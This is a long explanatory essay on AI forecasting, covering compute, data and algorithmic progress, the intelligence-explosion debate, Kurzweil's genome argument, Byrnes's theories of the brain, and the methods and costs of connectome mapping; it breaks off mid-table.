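Some of the measured progress comes from better training data rather than from chips or algorithms. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, took a published model design and a public collection of training text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on different combinations of the two, and tested them on ten fairly easy sets of questions. With a budget of 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newest text reduced the computing needed by a factor of 12, and the newest design by a factor of 3.7. The 2019 collection held only web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The 2025 collection came from a far larger scrape of the web, from which a trained program picked the text most likely to improve a model.

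Newer text and newer designs together improved efficiency by 1.57-fold a year, about half the rate in Ho and colleagues' central estimate. The experiment was too small to capture gains that appear only at scale, and careful selection of text may matter less for large models, which have room to absorb poorer material. Still, the result supports Beren Millidge's argument in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name for all the progress that growth in computing doesn't explain. Cleaner training text isn't "software" in the narrow sense used in the debate about the brain. A forecaster who extends the trend as if it measured the discovery of learning algorithms will expect them to arrive too fast.

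Patel and Han think work on model design mattered mainly because it made larger amounts of computing usable. As models and clusters of chips grow, training can become unstable or run out of memory, and much research aims to remove these obstacles. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives the example of long documents. Beyond a certain length, the original Transformer needed so much memory that the chips' arithmetic units would have been almost idle. A technique from 2019 reduced the memory needed but gave worse results, and later techniques recovered most of the loss. Adding chips would not have solved the problem efficiently, but the techniques would also have been of little use to anyone without many chips.

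### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of machine learning, argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit computing power had outperformed methods that rely on human knowledge of a subject. Researchers tend to build in what they know because it helps immediately on the computers they have. But computing keeps getting cheaper, and in slightly more time than a typical research project takes, general methods can use vastly more of it.

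One of Sutton's examples is chess. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, mainly by searching enormous numbers of possible moves. Most computer-chess researchers had been trying to use human understanding of the game, and they were dismayed. Sutton recalls that they "were not good losers" and dismissed the result as brute force.

If Sutton is right, which software is missing depends on the computer that will run it. On a slow machine, a chess program with good principles built in might beat one that can search only a few moves ahead, but the searching program wins once the machine is fast enough. More computing power therefore changes which algorithms are worth having, as well as how fast they run. An algorithm that looked unpromising on one generation of chips can turn out to be the missing software on the next.

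The reply is that search and learning, the two general methods Sutton recommends, are themselves algorithms, and people had to invent them and then find versions that worked well. The LSTM and the Transformer are both general learning methods, but Gundlach and colleagues estimate that developers in 2023 would have needed 352 times as much computing to get the same results from LSTMs as from Transformers. The computing that goes into notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year, so the better algorithm was worth roughly four years of that growth. That is a substantial saving, but sustained investment in hardware could have replaced it, at least for predicting text. The calculation doesn't cover abilities that LSTMs might never have learned at any affordable scale.

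Brain research could also fit the bitter lesson, because a learning algorithm taken from the brain would be the kind of general method that Sutton favours. The lesson counts more against Lloyd Watts's detailed models of the hearing system, because they build in a solution to one particular problem. A general learner with enough recordings and computing power might find a better solution by itself.

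### Whether automated research would run out of chips

AI systems now do part of the research that improves AI, so how well researchers can substitute for chips matters in practice. If software could do the work of a hundred times as many researchers, the laboratory in the table would progress 50 times as fast, 13 times as fast or no faster, depending on which row describes it. In the extreme case, which forecasters call a software intelligence explosion, AI finds better algorithms, these make it more capable, and it then finds still better ones, all without many additional chips.

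Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made a first attempt to estimate the elasticity of substitution between research labour and the computing used for research. In their baseline model, the two were strong substitutes, so automated research could keep accelerating. In an alternative model that accounted for the growing amount of computing needed for experiments at the scale of the largest models, the elasticity was about 0, which means the two were strong complements. For example, if a company has ten times as many research chips but its largest models also take ten times as much computing, it can run no more full-scale experiments than before.

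The data don't yet show which of the two models is right. Whitfill and Wu had little information on what companies spend on research computing and wages, and they hope to run randomised trials. Which model is right depends on whether small experiments are enough to show what will work in a large AI model. Some history suggests they aren't. Ho thinks training a model to reason at length before it answers would probably have been wasted on GPT-2, OpenAI's small 2019 model, though it proved very valuable for later, larger ones.

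Even if experiments needed little computing power, there might not be enough for the final training runs. Many models of an intelligence explosion depend on how much efficiency improves when the total research done doubles. If efficiency more than doubles, the feedback loop speeds up, and if it less than doubles, the loop fades. Published estimates fall on both sides of this threshold. Ho argues that they leave out an important cause of past progress. If much of the measured gain came from running a few algorithms on ever larger computers, analysts have credited researchers with gains that also required those computers.

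People who expect the loop to continue answer that automated researchers could look specifically for improvements that need no extra computing power, including better training data. Ho accepts that this is possible but suspects such improvements are hard to find, since human researchers would otherwise have found them already. He sees a roughly 15% chance that efficiency will improve 100,000-fold within a year of AI research being automated. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that data shortages would slow the process but not stop it.

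Human labour can be a bottleneck too, if AI speeds up only some of it. A reader discussing a note by Thomas Kwa, of the evaluation nonprofit METR, considers researchers who spend half their time writing code and half on other work. If each piece of research needs both in fixed amounts, instant coding could at most double their output. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this idea, treating research tasks as complements and letting AI do a growing share of them. It covers only whether AI can replace human thinking, not whether experiments could run short of chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats human labour, data and three separate uses of computing (experiments, training and running the AI researchers) as possible bottlenecks. "Hardware" in Kurzweil's premise covers all three uses, and a company could have plenty for one and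 too little for another.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence on how this works in practice comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over eleven weeks, METR's staff interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. They estimate that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

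Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that progress on Anthropic's version of an index combining many test scores has been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. METR attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI's help with research, though it calls this judgement substantially uncertain. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human involvement.

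METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, as Lorica (2026) also reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. This is evidence for Kurzweil's premise, since it means that more research effort can speed up progress without a matching jump in the size of training runs. Hardware may still have been contributing. If training compute grew fivefold a year both before and after October 2025, that growth would explain none of the speed-up but could still account for much of the progress.

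Other things besides AI's help can also change the pace. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that models trained to reason before answering have improved two to three times as fast as other models on several measures. These models get more trial-and-error training and use more computing power for each answer. METR itself thinks that causes other than AI's help probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025.

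Tadepalli argues that METR's 80% overlooks the chips used for experiments. By his formula, which he borrows from Ryan Greenblatt, doubling the speed of progress through labour alone would take about 3.5 times as much labour. Even if staff worked four times as fast at everything, progress would be only 2.1 times as fast. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt thought a fourfold speed-up of staff very unlikely at the time. But a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy them more chips. If labour and research computing both double, the speed of progress doubles, with labour accounting for 55% of the acceleration and chips for 45%. Some of the extra labour may come from new hires, and Tadepalli puts AI's share of the total acceleration below half.

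That argument relies on Anthropic's incentives, and the public cannot check it against what the company did. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. However, Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the individual bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot tell how close the company is to running short of chips for experiments.

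## How complex the brain's design is

A simple algorithm should take fewer experiments to find than a complicated one. Kurzweil's fourth premise is that the brain's design is simple enough for people to learn, and he uses the human genome to estimate how much there is to learn.

### Kurzweil's genome calculation

A finished brain contains far too much detail for anyone to master. Picking out one neuron among a hundred billion takes about 37 bits, so a plain list of where each of the 10¹⁴ synapses leads would fill about 460 terabytes. The genome that a brain grows from is much smaller. The biologist PZ Myers, in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain* (2010), quotes a version of Kurzweil's calculation with four steps:

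1. The human genome has about three billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities and so carries two bits, which makes six billion bits, or roughly 800 million bytes.
2. Much of this is repetition. Compression that loses no information reduces it to about 50 million bytes.
3. About half of that describes the brain, which leaves 25 million bytes.
4. At 25 bytes a line, this equals a million lines of code.

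The computational neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski agreed that a million lines might be enough to simulate the brain. Kurzweil's estimate of the useful information in the whole genome has varied. It was 23 million bytes in his 2001 essay on Edge and 30 to 100 million in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* (2006). The differences hardly affect the argument, since even the uncompressed genome would fit on a memory stick.

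Kurzweil says that so few instructions can produce so large a brain because they describe processes that begin at random and then organise themselves, and because they reuse the same parts. By his account, the cerebellum contains a module of four types of neuron that repeats about ten billion times, and an instruction to make ten billion copies is hardly longer than one to make ten.

Myers objected that the brain's design is not in the genome. "The genome is not the program; it's the data," he wrote. In his view the program is the growth of the organism, in which billions of cells respond to one another and to their surroundings. One of his examples is RHEB, a small protein that helps to control how cells multiply. He estimated that Kurzweil's method would reduce it to about 12 bytes of code. Nobody could have read its function from those bytes, and biologists discovered it by altering one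 protein and measuring what happened to others.

Myers concluded that Kurzweil would have to simulate the whole development of the brain, starting with how proteins fold, which was an unsolved problem in 2010. DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved it ten years later, though biologists still can't work out everything a protein does in a cell from its shape.

Kurzweil replied that he had never proposed to build a brain from its genome. He wanted to find the design by studying finished brains, and had brought up the genome only to answer people who thought a comparable system would need trillions of lines of code. In *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain*, Myers (2010) answered that a small seed puts no limit on the complexity of what grows from it. Counting the transistors in an Intel chip, he argued, would reveal nothing about how much information Microsoft Word contains.

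Myers is right that the length of a program depends on the machine that reads it. One line of code can draw a map if the computer already has a library of map-drawing routines. Similarly, the genome can be short partly because the cell and the laws of chemistry already provide much of what is needed to build a brain. A programmer who had to reproduce that chemistry would need far more than 25 million bytes, but one who needed only the resulting algorithm might need far less. The chip example is less convincing because people write a chip's software, whereas much of what an adult brain contains comes from experience, which engineers can give a machine by training it.

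The calculation gives a rough limit on how much information evolution put into the design, assuming a living cell is there to read it, but doesn't limit how much work it would take to discover that design. An encryption key may be only 32 bytes long, yet searching through all the possible keys would take longer than the age of the universe. Researchers have an easier task with the brain because they can measure it and test partial guesses, but even short algorithms can take a long time to find. A Transformer takes only a few hundred lines of code, for example, but it appeared 74 years after McCulloch and Pitts described their simplified neuron.

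### Learning from scratch

Myers accepts that the cortex repeats similar elements. He objects that each neuron is "as unique as a snowflake", that the differences matter, and that the genome does not specify them. Differences that the genome does not specify must come from chance or experience. Engineers could reproduce the effects of experience by training a machine, if they knew how the cortex learns.

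The neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed in the 1970s that every part of the cortex performs the same basic operation, whether it deals with sight, sound or movement. Neuroscientists call this idea cortical uniformity, but few take it literally. Most of the human cortex has six layers of cells, but some parts have only three. The layers also vary in thickness, and a 2016 map divides the cortex into 180 areas.

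Steven Byrnes argues in *"Learning from scratch" in the brain* (revised 2026) that the areas of the cortex run variations on a single algorithm. An engineer can give each part of a neural network its own learning rate, wiring and training goal without changing the method by which it learns. He also points out that six-layered cortex shades gradually into three-layered cortex. Similarly, an engineer can shrink certain parts of a neural network until they disappear, and the network will still be able to learn at each step, whereas nobody could turn a program that sorts lists into one that solves logic puzzles by small steps and have something useful at every stage. Byrnes expects that a researcher who thoroughly understood one area of the cortex would be well on the way to understanding all the others.

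Byrnes argues that a single algorithm could do such different jobs because the cortex learns all of them from scratch, which means that its first signals are no more useful to the animal than random ones. Transformers also learn from scratch, and the same design can learn to produce text, images, music or robot movements, depending on its training.

A brain region that learns from scratch can still have much innate structure. In Byrnes's account, the genome specifies the learning algorithm, the large-scale wiring and settings such as how fast each region learns, while the knowledge comes from experience. He thinks the cerebellum and the striatum, a structure beneath the cortex, learn from scratch too. Together with the cortex, they make up about 90% of the brain's volume.

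If he is right, a newborn's useful behaviour must come from other parts of the brain, chiefly the brainstem. Blumberg and Adolph, whose 2023 work Byrnes cites, argue that the cortex doesn't control a baby's eyes, face, head or limbs at birth and gains control gradually over the first year and beyond. This kind of evidence is hard to interpret, though. A three-month-old has been awake for about four million seconds and may have started learning in the womb, so an early ability isn't necessarily innate. Psychologists have also disagreed for decades about whether newborns imitate adults who stick out their tongues, since babies do the same at flashing lights.

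The wiring of the cerebellum provides a different kind of evidence. It contains about 50 billion granule cells, which combine incoming signals in many ways. A genome of less than a gigabyte could hardly specify every connection, and in genetically identical fruit flies, the connections of cells that do a similar job differ from one fly to another. If the combinations are random, the neurons that receive them must learn which ones matter before they can do anything useful with them. Byrnes relies most on his experience that the hypothesis keeps leading to good explanations of other facts about the brain. That should count for less with other people, because he is the judge of which explanations are good.

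The hypothesis supports Kurzweil's premise because a learning algorithm is usually much simpler than what it produces. Researchers find neurons with intricate and puzzling responses in trained image-recognition networks, but a fairly simple training procedure produced those responses. Byrnes adds that the brain's algorithm has to be general, since people used it to invent quantum mechanics, which is unlike anything their ancestors had to deal with. He doubts that a collection of special-purpose tricks could have done that. But he thinks finding the algorithm could take five years or a hundred.

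The neuroscientist Anthony Zador starts from the small size of the genome and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In *A critique of pure learning* (2019), he argues that animals owe most of their behaviour to the wiring they are born with. A colt can walk within hours of birth, and spiders are born ready to hunt. The genome is too small to list the brain's connections, so Zador reasons that it holds compressed wiring rules, refined by evolution, that let young animals learn quickly. An engineer who copied only the brain's learning rule would leave out much of what makes the brain effective.

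Byrnes replies that Zador treats the brain as a single unit and never considers that the cortex might differ completely from the brainstem. A colt could walk using its brainstem before its cortex had learned anything. Evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker would reject this answer because they think the cortex itself contains innate modules. Byrnes admits he can't tell how many neuroscientists agree with him, since few have asked which parts of the brain learn from scratch.

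Kurzweil's limit on the amount of information holds even if Zador is right, because Zador's wiring rules also have to fit in the genome. But researchers would then have much more to discover. They would have to find separate rules for many circuits, and they might learn little about one circuit from how another developed.

### Learning and steering

If Byrnes is right, humans and squirrels have roughly the same learning algorithm, so something else must explain why people learn to gossip and squirrels learn to bury nuts. His *Two subsystems: Learning & Steering* (revised 2026) divides the brain into a learning subsystem, the roughly 90% that learns from scratch, and a steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, that is largely hardwired. The steering subsystem runs reflexes such as vomiting and goosebumps, and it sends the reward signals that shape what the rest of the brain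 learns.

Each subsystem needs its own sensory processing. A mouse, for example, runs away when a dark shape expands in the upper part of its view, because the shape is often a bird of prey. This reflex depends on the superior colliculus, a separate visual system in the brainstem that has built-in detectors. The genome can't connect the reflex to the visual cortex, because nothing determines in advance which cortical neurons will come to recognise birds.

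Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind neuroscience researcher who now runs Convergent Research, suspects that much of the brain's complexity is in its reward signals. AI developers usually train their systems on mathematically simple goals, such as predicting the next word. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, Marblestone offers the "personal hunch" that evolution produced many specialised loss functions. These would train different areas of the brain and switch on at different stages of development, giving a child's brain a built-in curriculum.

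His main example, which follows Byrnes's theory, is the fear of spiders. Suppose people have an innate reflex to flinch when something small and dark moves quickly towards their body. The reflex is crude, and the words "there's a spider on your back" would not trigger it. But a group of neurons, perhaps in the amygdala, learns to predict the flinch from activity in the cortex a moment before. Connections that help the prediction survive, and the others weaken. Once a child has a concept of spiders, activity in the neurons for that concept predicts flinching well. From then on the word alone can set off the fear, and so can a book about spiders or a room that had spiders in it.

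The genome therefore needs to specify only a detector for skittering objects and a group of neurons that learns to predict the reflex. The child's own learning extends the fear to new situations, so the genome doesn't need to describe books or rooms. Marblestone's Asterisk essay *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* reports Byrnes's estimate that the brain may have hundreds or thousands of such predictors, including some for laughter, crying and social status. Patel suggests in the interview that a reward function might take only one line of code, so a thousand of them would add little to the genome. Marblestone accepts the general idea but thinks wiring up the steering subsystem, with its separate senses, would need a large share of the genetic information.

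Recent maps of the mouse brain, which sort neurons by their active genes, fit this division. Chen and Macosko (2026) point out in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* that deep regions such as the hypothalamus and brainstem have the greatest variety of neuron types. The areas of the cortex contain largely the same types, with modest local differences. Our ancestors' cortex doubled in size compared with that of chimpanzees in only six million years, which would have been easier if evolution mostly had to add more of the same cells.

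These maps are indirect evidence about rewards, because many types of neuron may exist for other brainstem tasks, such as swallowing, which requires dozens of muscles to contract in a precise order. Chen and Macosko credit Byrnes with inspiring the idea of the two subsystems, so their interpretation does not independently confirm his. Fruit flies provide more direct evidence. They have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of the brain region where flies learn associations. This suggests that even a very small brain uses many separate training signals.

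How hard the brain is to reverse-engineer depends heavily on which part of it is complicated. Kurzweil expected repetition to save researchers most of the work, and in the cortex it might. But Chen and Macosko think biologists will have to study the steering subsystem's thousands of cell types exhaustively.

Byrnes thinks AI developers could ignore nearly all of it. An AI doesn't need to vomit or fear heights, and people with very unusual social instincts can be highly intelligent. He guesses that general intelligence needs only a few innate drives, such as curiosity and a tendency to pay attention to human language, and that engineers could write these without deciphering the hypothalamus. But Marblestone thinks specialised rewards may help explain why people learn so much from so little data. If he is right, the part of the brain that is hardest to reverse-engineer contains some of its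 most valuable software.

### Birds, planes and the complexity brake

Paul Allen and Mark Greaves expected the brain to look more complicated the more closely scientists studied it. *The Pace Of Progress* (The Dish, 2011) quotes their claim that understanding the brain's structure is "getting harder as we learn more". This complexity brake would work against the exponential progress that Kurzweil predicted, because each discovery would reveal more to explain.

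Maps of cell types only partly support Allen and Greaves. Biologists have now identified thousands of types of neuron in the mouse brain, which is the sort of result the two had in mind. But many neuroscientists had expected the cortex to be at least as varied as other regions, and one 2004 estimate allowed for up to 1,000 cell types there. Closer study has made the brainstem look more complicated and the cortex more repetitive.

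The brake also matters less if engineers don't need a full explanation of the brain. In *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety series just finished*, Byrnes says the knowledge they do need is like knowing how to train an image-recognition network.

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo goes further in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021). He argues that the brain's complexity is almost no evidence that AI will be hard to build, because the brain would look complex and mysterious even if AI were easy. He imagines a sceptic in the late 1800s who lists everything engineers don't understand about birds. Birds flap their wings, soar long distances without flapping and respond to tiny eddies in the air, and no machine of the time could do the same. The sceptic would have been right about birds, but wrong to conclude that flying machines would be hard to build, because they needed hardly any of these abilities.

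Kokotajlo thinks the main obstacle to powered flight was the engine. Data on historical engines, collected by his research assistant, showed that powered flight arrived at about the time engines matched bird muscle in power for their weight. He concludes that insight and experiment decided who invented the aeroplane but made little difference to which decade it was invented in.

For AI, he treats network size and training time as the counterparts of engine power. Suppose that a simple network ten times the size of a human brain, trained for ten times as long, would be enough for transformative AI. Evolution could hardly have used that design. A brain ten times as large would consume ten times the energy and make birth even harder, and a childhood ten times as long would give predators and accidents more time to kill the child. Natural selection would instead favour instincts and intricate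 shortcuts that got the same abilities out of a smaller brain and less experience, and neuroscientists would then find the kind of complexity they find now.

Someone who cites a feature of the brain as a reason to expect slow progress must therefore show that AI needs it, and that engineers won't find a way to reproduce it soon after their networks match the brain in size and training. Kokotajlo sketches how someone could make such a case about learning from small amounts of data. An AI that took much longer than a person to learn to run a company would make expensive mistakes, and the world might change before it had learned enough. Decades of research had not closed the gap, and larger networks seemed to narrow it too slowly. Kokotajlo calls this a good argument but isn't convinced by it. He suspects that someone in 1895 could have argued just as plausibly that flying machines would need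 to be as energy-efficient as birds.

Flight is only one case, and Kokotajlo himself calls it weak evidence. He guessed that power-to-weight was the important variable before he saw the data, but he already knew how aeroplanes had turned out. People forecasting AI now lack that hindsight, just as people forecasting flight in 1880 did. His argument is strongest as a reply to Allen and Greaves. It removes their reason for expecting a long delay but gives little reason to expect a short one.

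Kokotajlo's reading of the history also weakens the case for studying brains. If AI can succeed without most of what makes the brain complicated, years of brain research could go into details that engineers don't need. His reading supports Kurzweil's timetable but undermines Kurzweil's method, since it implies that human-level AI would arrive at about the same time even if neuroscience contributed little.

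*Brains, Planes, Blimps, and Algorithms* uses the same history to support studying brains. The Wright brothers spent a lot of time observing birds. They helped develop simple models of lift, tested and refined them in wind tunnels, and used the results to design gliders and finally an aeroplane. They copied the principle of the wing but not the feathers or the flapping. Allen and Greaves's comparison, which Big Think quotes, was about simulating a bird, which the Wrights did not need to do. Studying nature can therefore be useful even if Kokotajlo is right about the decade.

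The brain's counterpart to lift would have to be a principle that also works outside biology. Byrnes's general learning algorithm would qualify if it exists, and a few of the brainstem's training signals might too, but most brainstem reflexes would not.

### Upbringing and culture

A learning algorithm taken from the brain would start with no more knowledge than a newborn's cortex. Myers made a similar point when he remarked that a perfect emulator of an Intel chip doesn't come with a copy of the video game *Halo: Reach*. A gamer can buy the missing software, but a person has to acquire the equivalent over many years from parents, friends, teachers and books.

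Much of what people learn from their culture is knowledge that no individual could have worked out alone. Patel attributes this idea to the anthropologist Joseph Henrich and others, and gives the example of a bean that is poisonous unless the cook gets every step of a complicated ten-step procedure right. Societies discovered recipes like this through generations of trial and error, and children learn them from their elders. If a large part of human intelligence is inherited this way, an exact copy of the brain's algorithm would still be far from human-level AI until somebody had raised and taught it.

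Children also seem to have innate tendencies that help them learn from other people. Ullman, Harari and Dorfman proposed a model of this in 2012, which Marblestone describes in Asterisk. In their model, an infant notices when one object makes another move, and treats whatever caused the movement as a hand. People tend to look towards hands, so the infant can learn to tell where someone is looking. The child can then attend to the same thing as a parent and imitate what the parent does with it. A machine without such tendencies might learn very well but learn the wrong things. Byrnes imagines one driven only by curiosity, which finds deeper and deeper patterns in the shapes of clouds and ignores people.

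A machine could get its culture by reading. Language models already learn from more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, and a brain-like algorithm could use the same material. Text leaves out some things, such as skills people pass on by demonstration and correction, but it's unclear how much of this a machine would need for intellectual work. Developers would also have to bring up only one machine successfully, because they could copy the result, as Kurzweil's company did with its speech recogniser. But they would still have to partly bring up a machine to test each candidate algorithm, and if that required live contact with people, faster chips would do little to shorten it.

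## Mapping the brain's wiring

Kurzweil's fifth premise is that scanning and simulation will expose how the brain works. He hoped for sensors that could follow signals through a living brain, but much of the progress since 2005 has come from slicing and photographing dead brains. The resulting map, called a connectome, shows which neurons connect to which and through how many synapses, but not the signals that pass between them.

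### From tissue to map

The thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres wide, more than a thousand times thinner than a human hair. To follow them and recognise synapses, mappers need images with a resolution of 10 to 20 nanometres, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. An ordinary light microscope blurs together anything less than about 250 nanometres apart, so nearly all the maps so far come from electron microscopes, which use electrons instead of light.

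Researchers pump chemicals through the animal's brain as they kill it, to preserve the tissue. They remove the brain and stain it with heavy metals such as osmium, which make the cell membranes stand out. Then they cut the tissue into slices, typically 30 to 100 nanometres thick, and photograph each one. A cubic millimetre of mouse cortex took roughly 28,000 slices (Princeton University, 2025). For a recent map of a male fruit fly, researchers cut the nervous system into 66 pieces, then repeatedly scanned the surface of each piece and shaved off a thin layer. UKRI's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience* says seven electron microscopes did this for a year.

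Software lines up the images and traces each neuron from one image to the next. One such program, a flood-filling network, starts from a single pixel and finds all the others that belong to the same cell. Other software marks the synapses. A fibre one millimetre long can pass through 50,000 images, so even rare mistakes matter. The software sometimes splits a neuron into pieces or merges two neurons into one. People then check and correct the tracing, which mappers call proofreading. MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* puts the human labour for the male fly at 44 years, or about half an hour per neuron.

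Researchers can write the finished map as a matrix, with one row and one column for each neuron. Here is an invented example with three neurons:

| Sending neuron | Synapses onto A | Synapses onto B | Synapses onto C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 12 | 3 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| C | 5 | 0 | 0 |

Neuron A makes 12 synapses onto B, but B makes none onto A. The two counts can differ because most synapses carry signals in only one direction. Proofreading matters because software errors change the matrix. If the software splits off the branch of A that leads to B, the 12 becomes a 0. If it merges B with C, the map shows two neurons, and the merged one appears to make seven synapses onto itself.

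The male fly's matrix has about 28 billion entries. The fly has only about 125 million synapses, so more than 99% of the entries are zero.

### Enlarging the tissue

Expansion microscopy, which dates from 2015, enlarges brain tissue so that light microscopes can show finer detail. Researchers embed the tissue in a gel that swells in water and stretches the tissue evenly. If the tissue grows twentyfold in each direction, two points that were 15 nanometres apart are then 300 nanometres apart, far enough for a light microscope to distinguish them.

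The method can also label molecules, because expanded tissue can take up fluorescent dyes that attach to particular proteins. Electron microscopes produce grey images that show the shapes of cells but very little of their chemistry. In 2025 Tavakoli and colleagues published a version of the method called LICONN and tested it on samples of mouse cortex and hippocampus. Zanichelli and colleagues report that tracing with LICONN was about as accurate as with the best electron-microscope methods. The same images showed which synapses were excitatory (making the receiving cell more likely to fire) and which were inhibitory (making it less likely to fire).

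LICONN is slower than electron microscopy for now. It took 6.5 hours to image a thousandth of a cubic millimetre, so one microscope would need about 370 years to image a mouse brain. One of the fastest electron microscopes, which scans with 91 beams at once, would need about 80 years. But an advanced electron microscope can cost up to $10 million, while LICONN used a fairly inexpensive microscope of a standard type. Researchers could replace it with a faster one. It is less clear whether they can expand an entire mammalian brain without distorting it.

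Researchers can also add chemical information to an electron-microscope map by photographing the animal first. In *A connectomic resource for neural cataloguing and circuit dissection*, Petkova, Januszewski and colleagues used a week-old zebrafish whose excitatory and inhibitory neurons glowed in different colours. They imaged the living fish with a light microscope, then sliced its brain for electron microscopy and matched the two sets of images. This let them label more than 40,000 neurons.

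### What researchers have mapped

Only worms and flies have complete, proofread maps. The table lists the main results.

| Tissue | Published | Neurons | Synapses | Proofreading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm *C. elegans*, whole nervous system | 1986 | 302 | several thousand | complete |
| Female fruit fly, brain | October 2024 | 139,255 | over 50 million | complete |
| Male fruit fly, brain and nerve cord | September 2026 | about 166,700 | about 125 million | complete |
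| Larval zebrafish, brain and upper spinal cord | June 2025 (preprint) | at least 116,000 | about 30 million | under way |
| Mouse, 1 mm³ of visual cortex | April 2025 | about 120,000 | 523 million | about 1,700 neurons |
| Human, 1 mm³ of temporal cortex | 2024 | about 16,000 cells | 150 million | 104 cells at release |

John White, Sydney Brenner and their colleagues traced the worm's neurons by hand, combining images from several animals. A fly map followed nearly 40 years later. The FlyWire consortium began mapping the female fly's brain in 2019, with scientists and trained proofreaders correcting neurons that AI had traced. In *A connectomics milestone*, Januszewski and Jain (2026) describe the male fly's map as the largest brain map so far by number of neurons. It includes the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, so researchers can trace a pathway from the eyes to the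 legs.

The zebrafish has nearly as many neurons as a fly, but its map is far from finished. To fill in one entry of the matrix, researchers have to trace both sides of a synapse back to a cell body. Petkova and colleagues' software traced the receiving side for over 30% of synapses but the sending side for fewer than 2%, and it did not reconstruct any neuron completely. In September 2026, Januszewski and Jain still described the fully proofread zebrafish map as upcoming.

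The mouse map, from the MICrONS project, covers about a five-hundredth of the brain. The human sample, which surgeons removed during an operation for epilepsy, is less than a millionth of a human brain. Many fibres run out of these blocks, and the maps can't show where they lead. A US government programme plans to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to build the infrastructure for a complete mouse map by 2033.

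The neuroscientist Davi Bock, whose laboratory took the 21 million images behind the female fly's map, told The New York Times (2025) that mapping a whole mouse brain was "totally doable". The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026) reports that he instead wants to make many smaller maps for researchers who lack the equipment, so that they can compare brains. One large map can't show which features all brains of a species share and which belong to one animal.

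### What a map costs

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the worm's map cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money, compared with about $100 per neuron for recent larval zebrafish projects. The male fly's map would have cost about $2.75 billion at the worm's price and about $17 million at the zebrafish price.

Mouse neurons are much larger than fly neurons and have more branches. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Max Schons, who led the project behind Zanichelli and colleagues' report, writes that a fly neuron takes 20 to 30 minutes to proofread, while a mouse neuron can take 40 hours or more. He estimates that proofreading alone costs about $1,000 per rodent neuron.

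In 2023 the research charity Wellcome studied what it would take to map all 70 million neurons of a mouse. Schons gives its estimates as $200–300 million for imaging and $7–21 billion for proofreading, with the whole project taking up to 17 years. Wellcome's *Scaling up connectomics* puts the proofreading at about 100,000 person-years, or roughly three hours per neuron. Schons's figure of 40 hours per neuron comes from one of the hardest types to trace, so it is probably too high as an average, but if every neuron took that long, the job would need 1.4 million person-years. Zanichelli and colleagues, citing the same study, write that the cost of proofreading "could reach upwards of $1 billion". These estimates are too rough to set a budget, but they show that proofreading was the main expense in 2023.

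In *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains*, Payne (2024) says proofreading makes up more than 95% of the total cost, so automating it would make mapping far less expensive. Google's PATHFINDER program joins fragments of neurons and checks whether the result has the shape of a real neuron. In a test on high-quality images, it sped up proofreading 84-fold. If it did as well on an entire mouse brain, Wellcome's estimate of $7–21 billion would fall to about $80–250 million, roughly the cost of imaging.

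Payne's organisation, the nonprofit E11 Bio, wants to make neurons easier to tell apart. Its method makes each neuron produce a random combination of proteins, which acts as a barcode. If a fibre disappears in a damaged slice, software can use the barcode to find it again on the other side. Eighteen proteins, each present or absent, give 2¹⁸, or 262,144, combinations. About 270 mouse neurons would still share each barcode on average, so E11 Bio plans to add more proteins. It also has to get the barcodes into nearly every neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues mention a virus, injected into the blood, that can deliver genes to only 5–20% of the brain's cells.

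In late 2024 E11 Bio aimed to make a mouse connectome 100 times cheaper within five years. Payne estimates that later maps would cost tens of millions of dollars, once somebody has paid for the microscopes and the development, a figure people sometimes mistake for E11 Bio's goal. Schons expects the first map to cost in the low hundreds of millions, assuming that proofreading is mostly automatic by then. Cheaper proofreading would make other costs, such as storage, more important. Payne notes that storing the raw images of one mouse brain in the cloud would cost more than $1 billion, so laboratories would have to compress them as they arrive.

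### From a mouse to a human

A human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse brain and about 2,400 times the volume. The simplest way to estimate the work of mapping a human brain is to multiply the imaging work for a mouse brain by 2,400, the ratio of volumes, and the proofreading work by 1,200, the ratio of neurons.

| | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|
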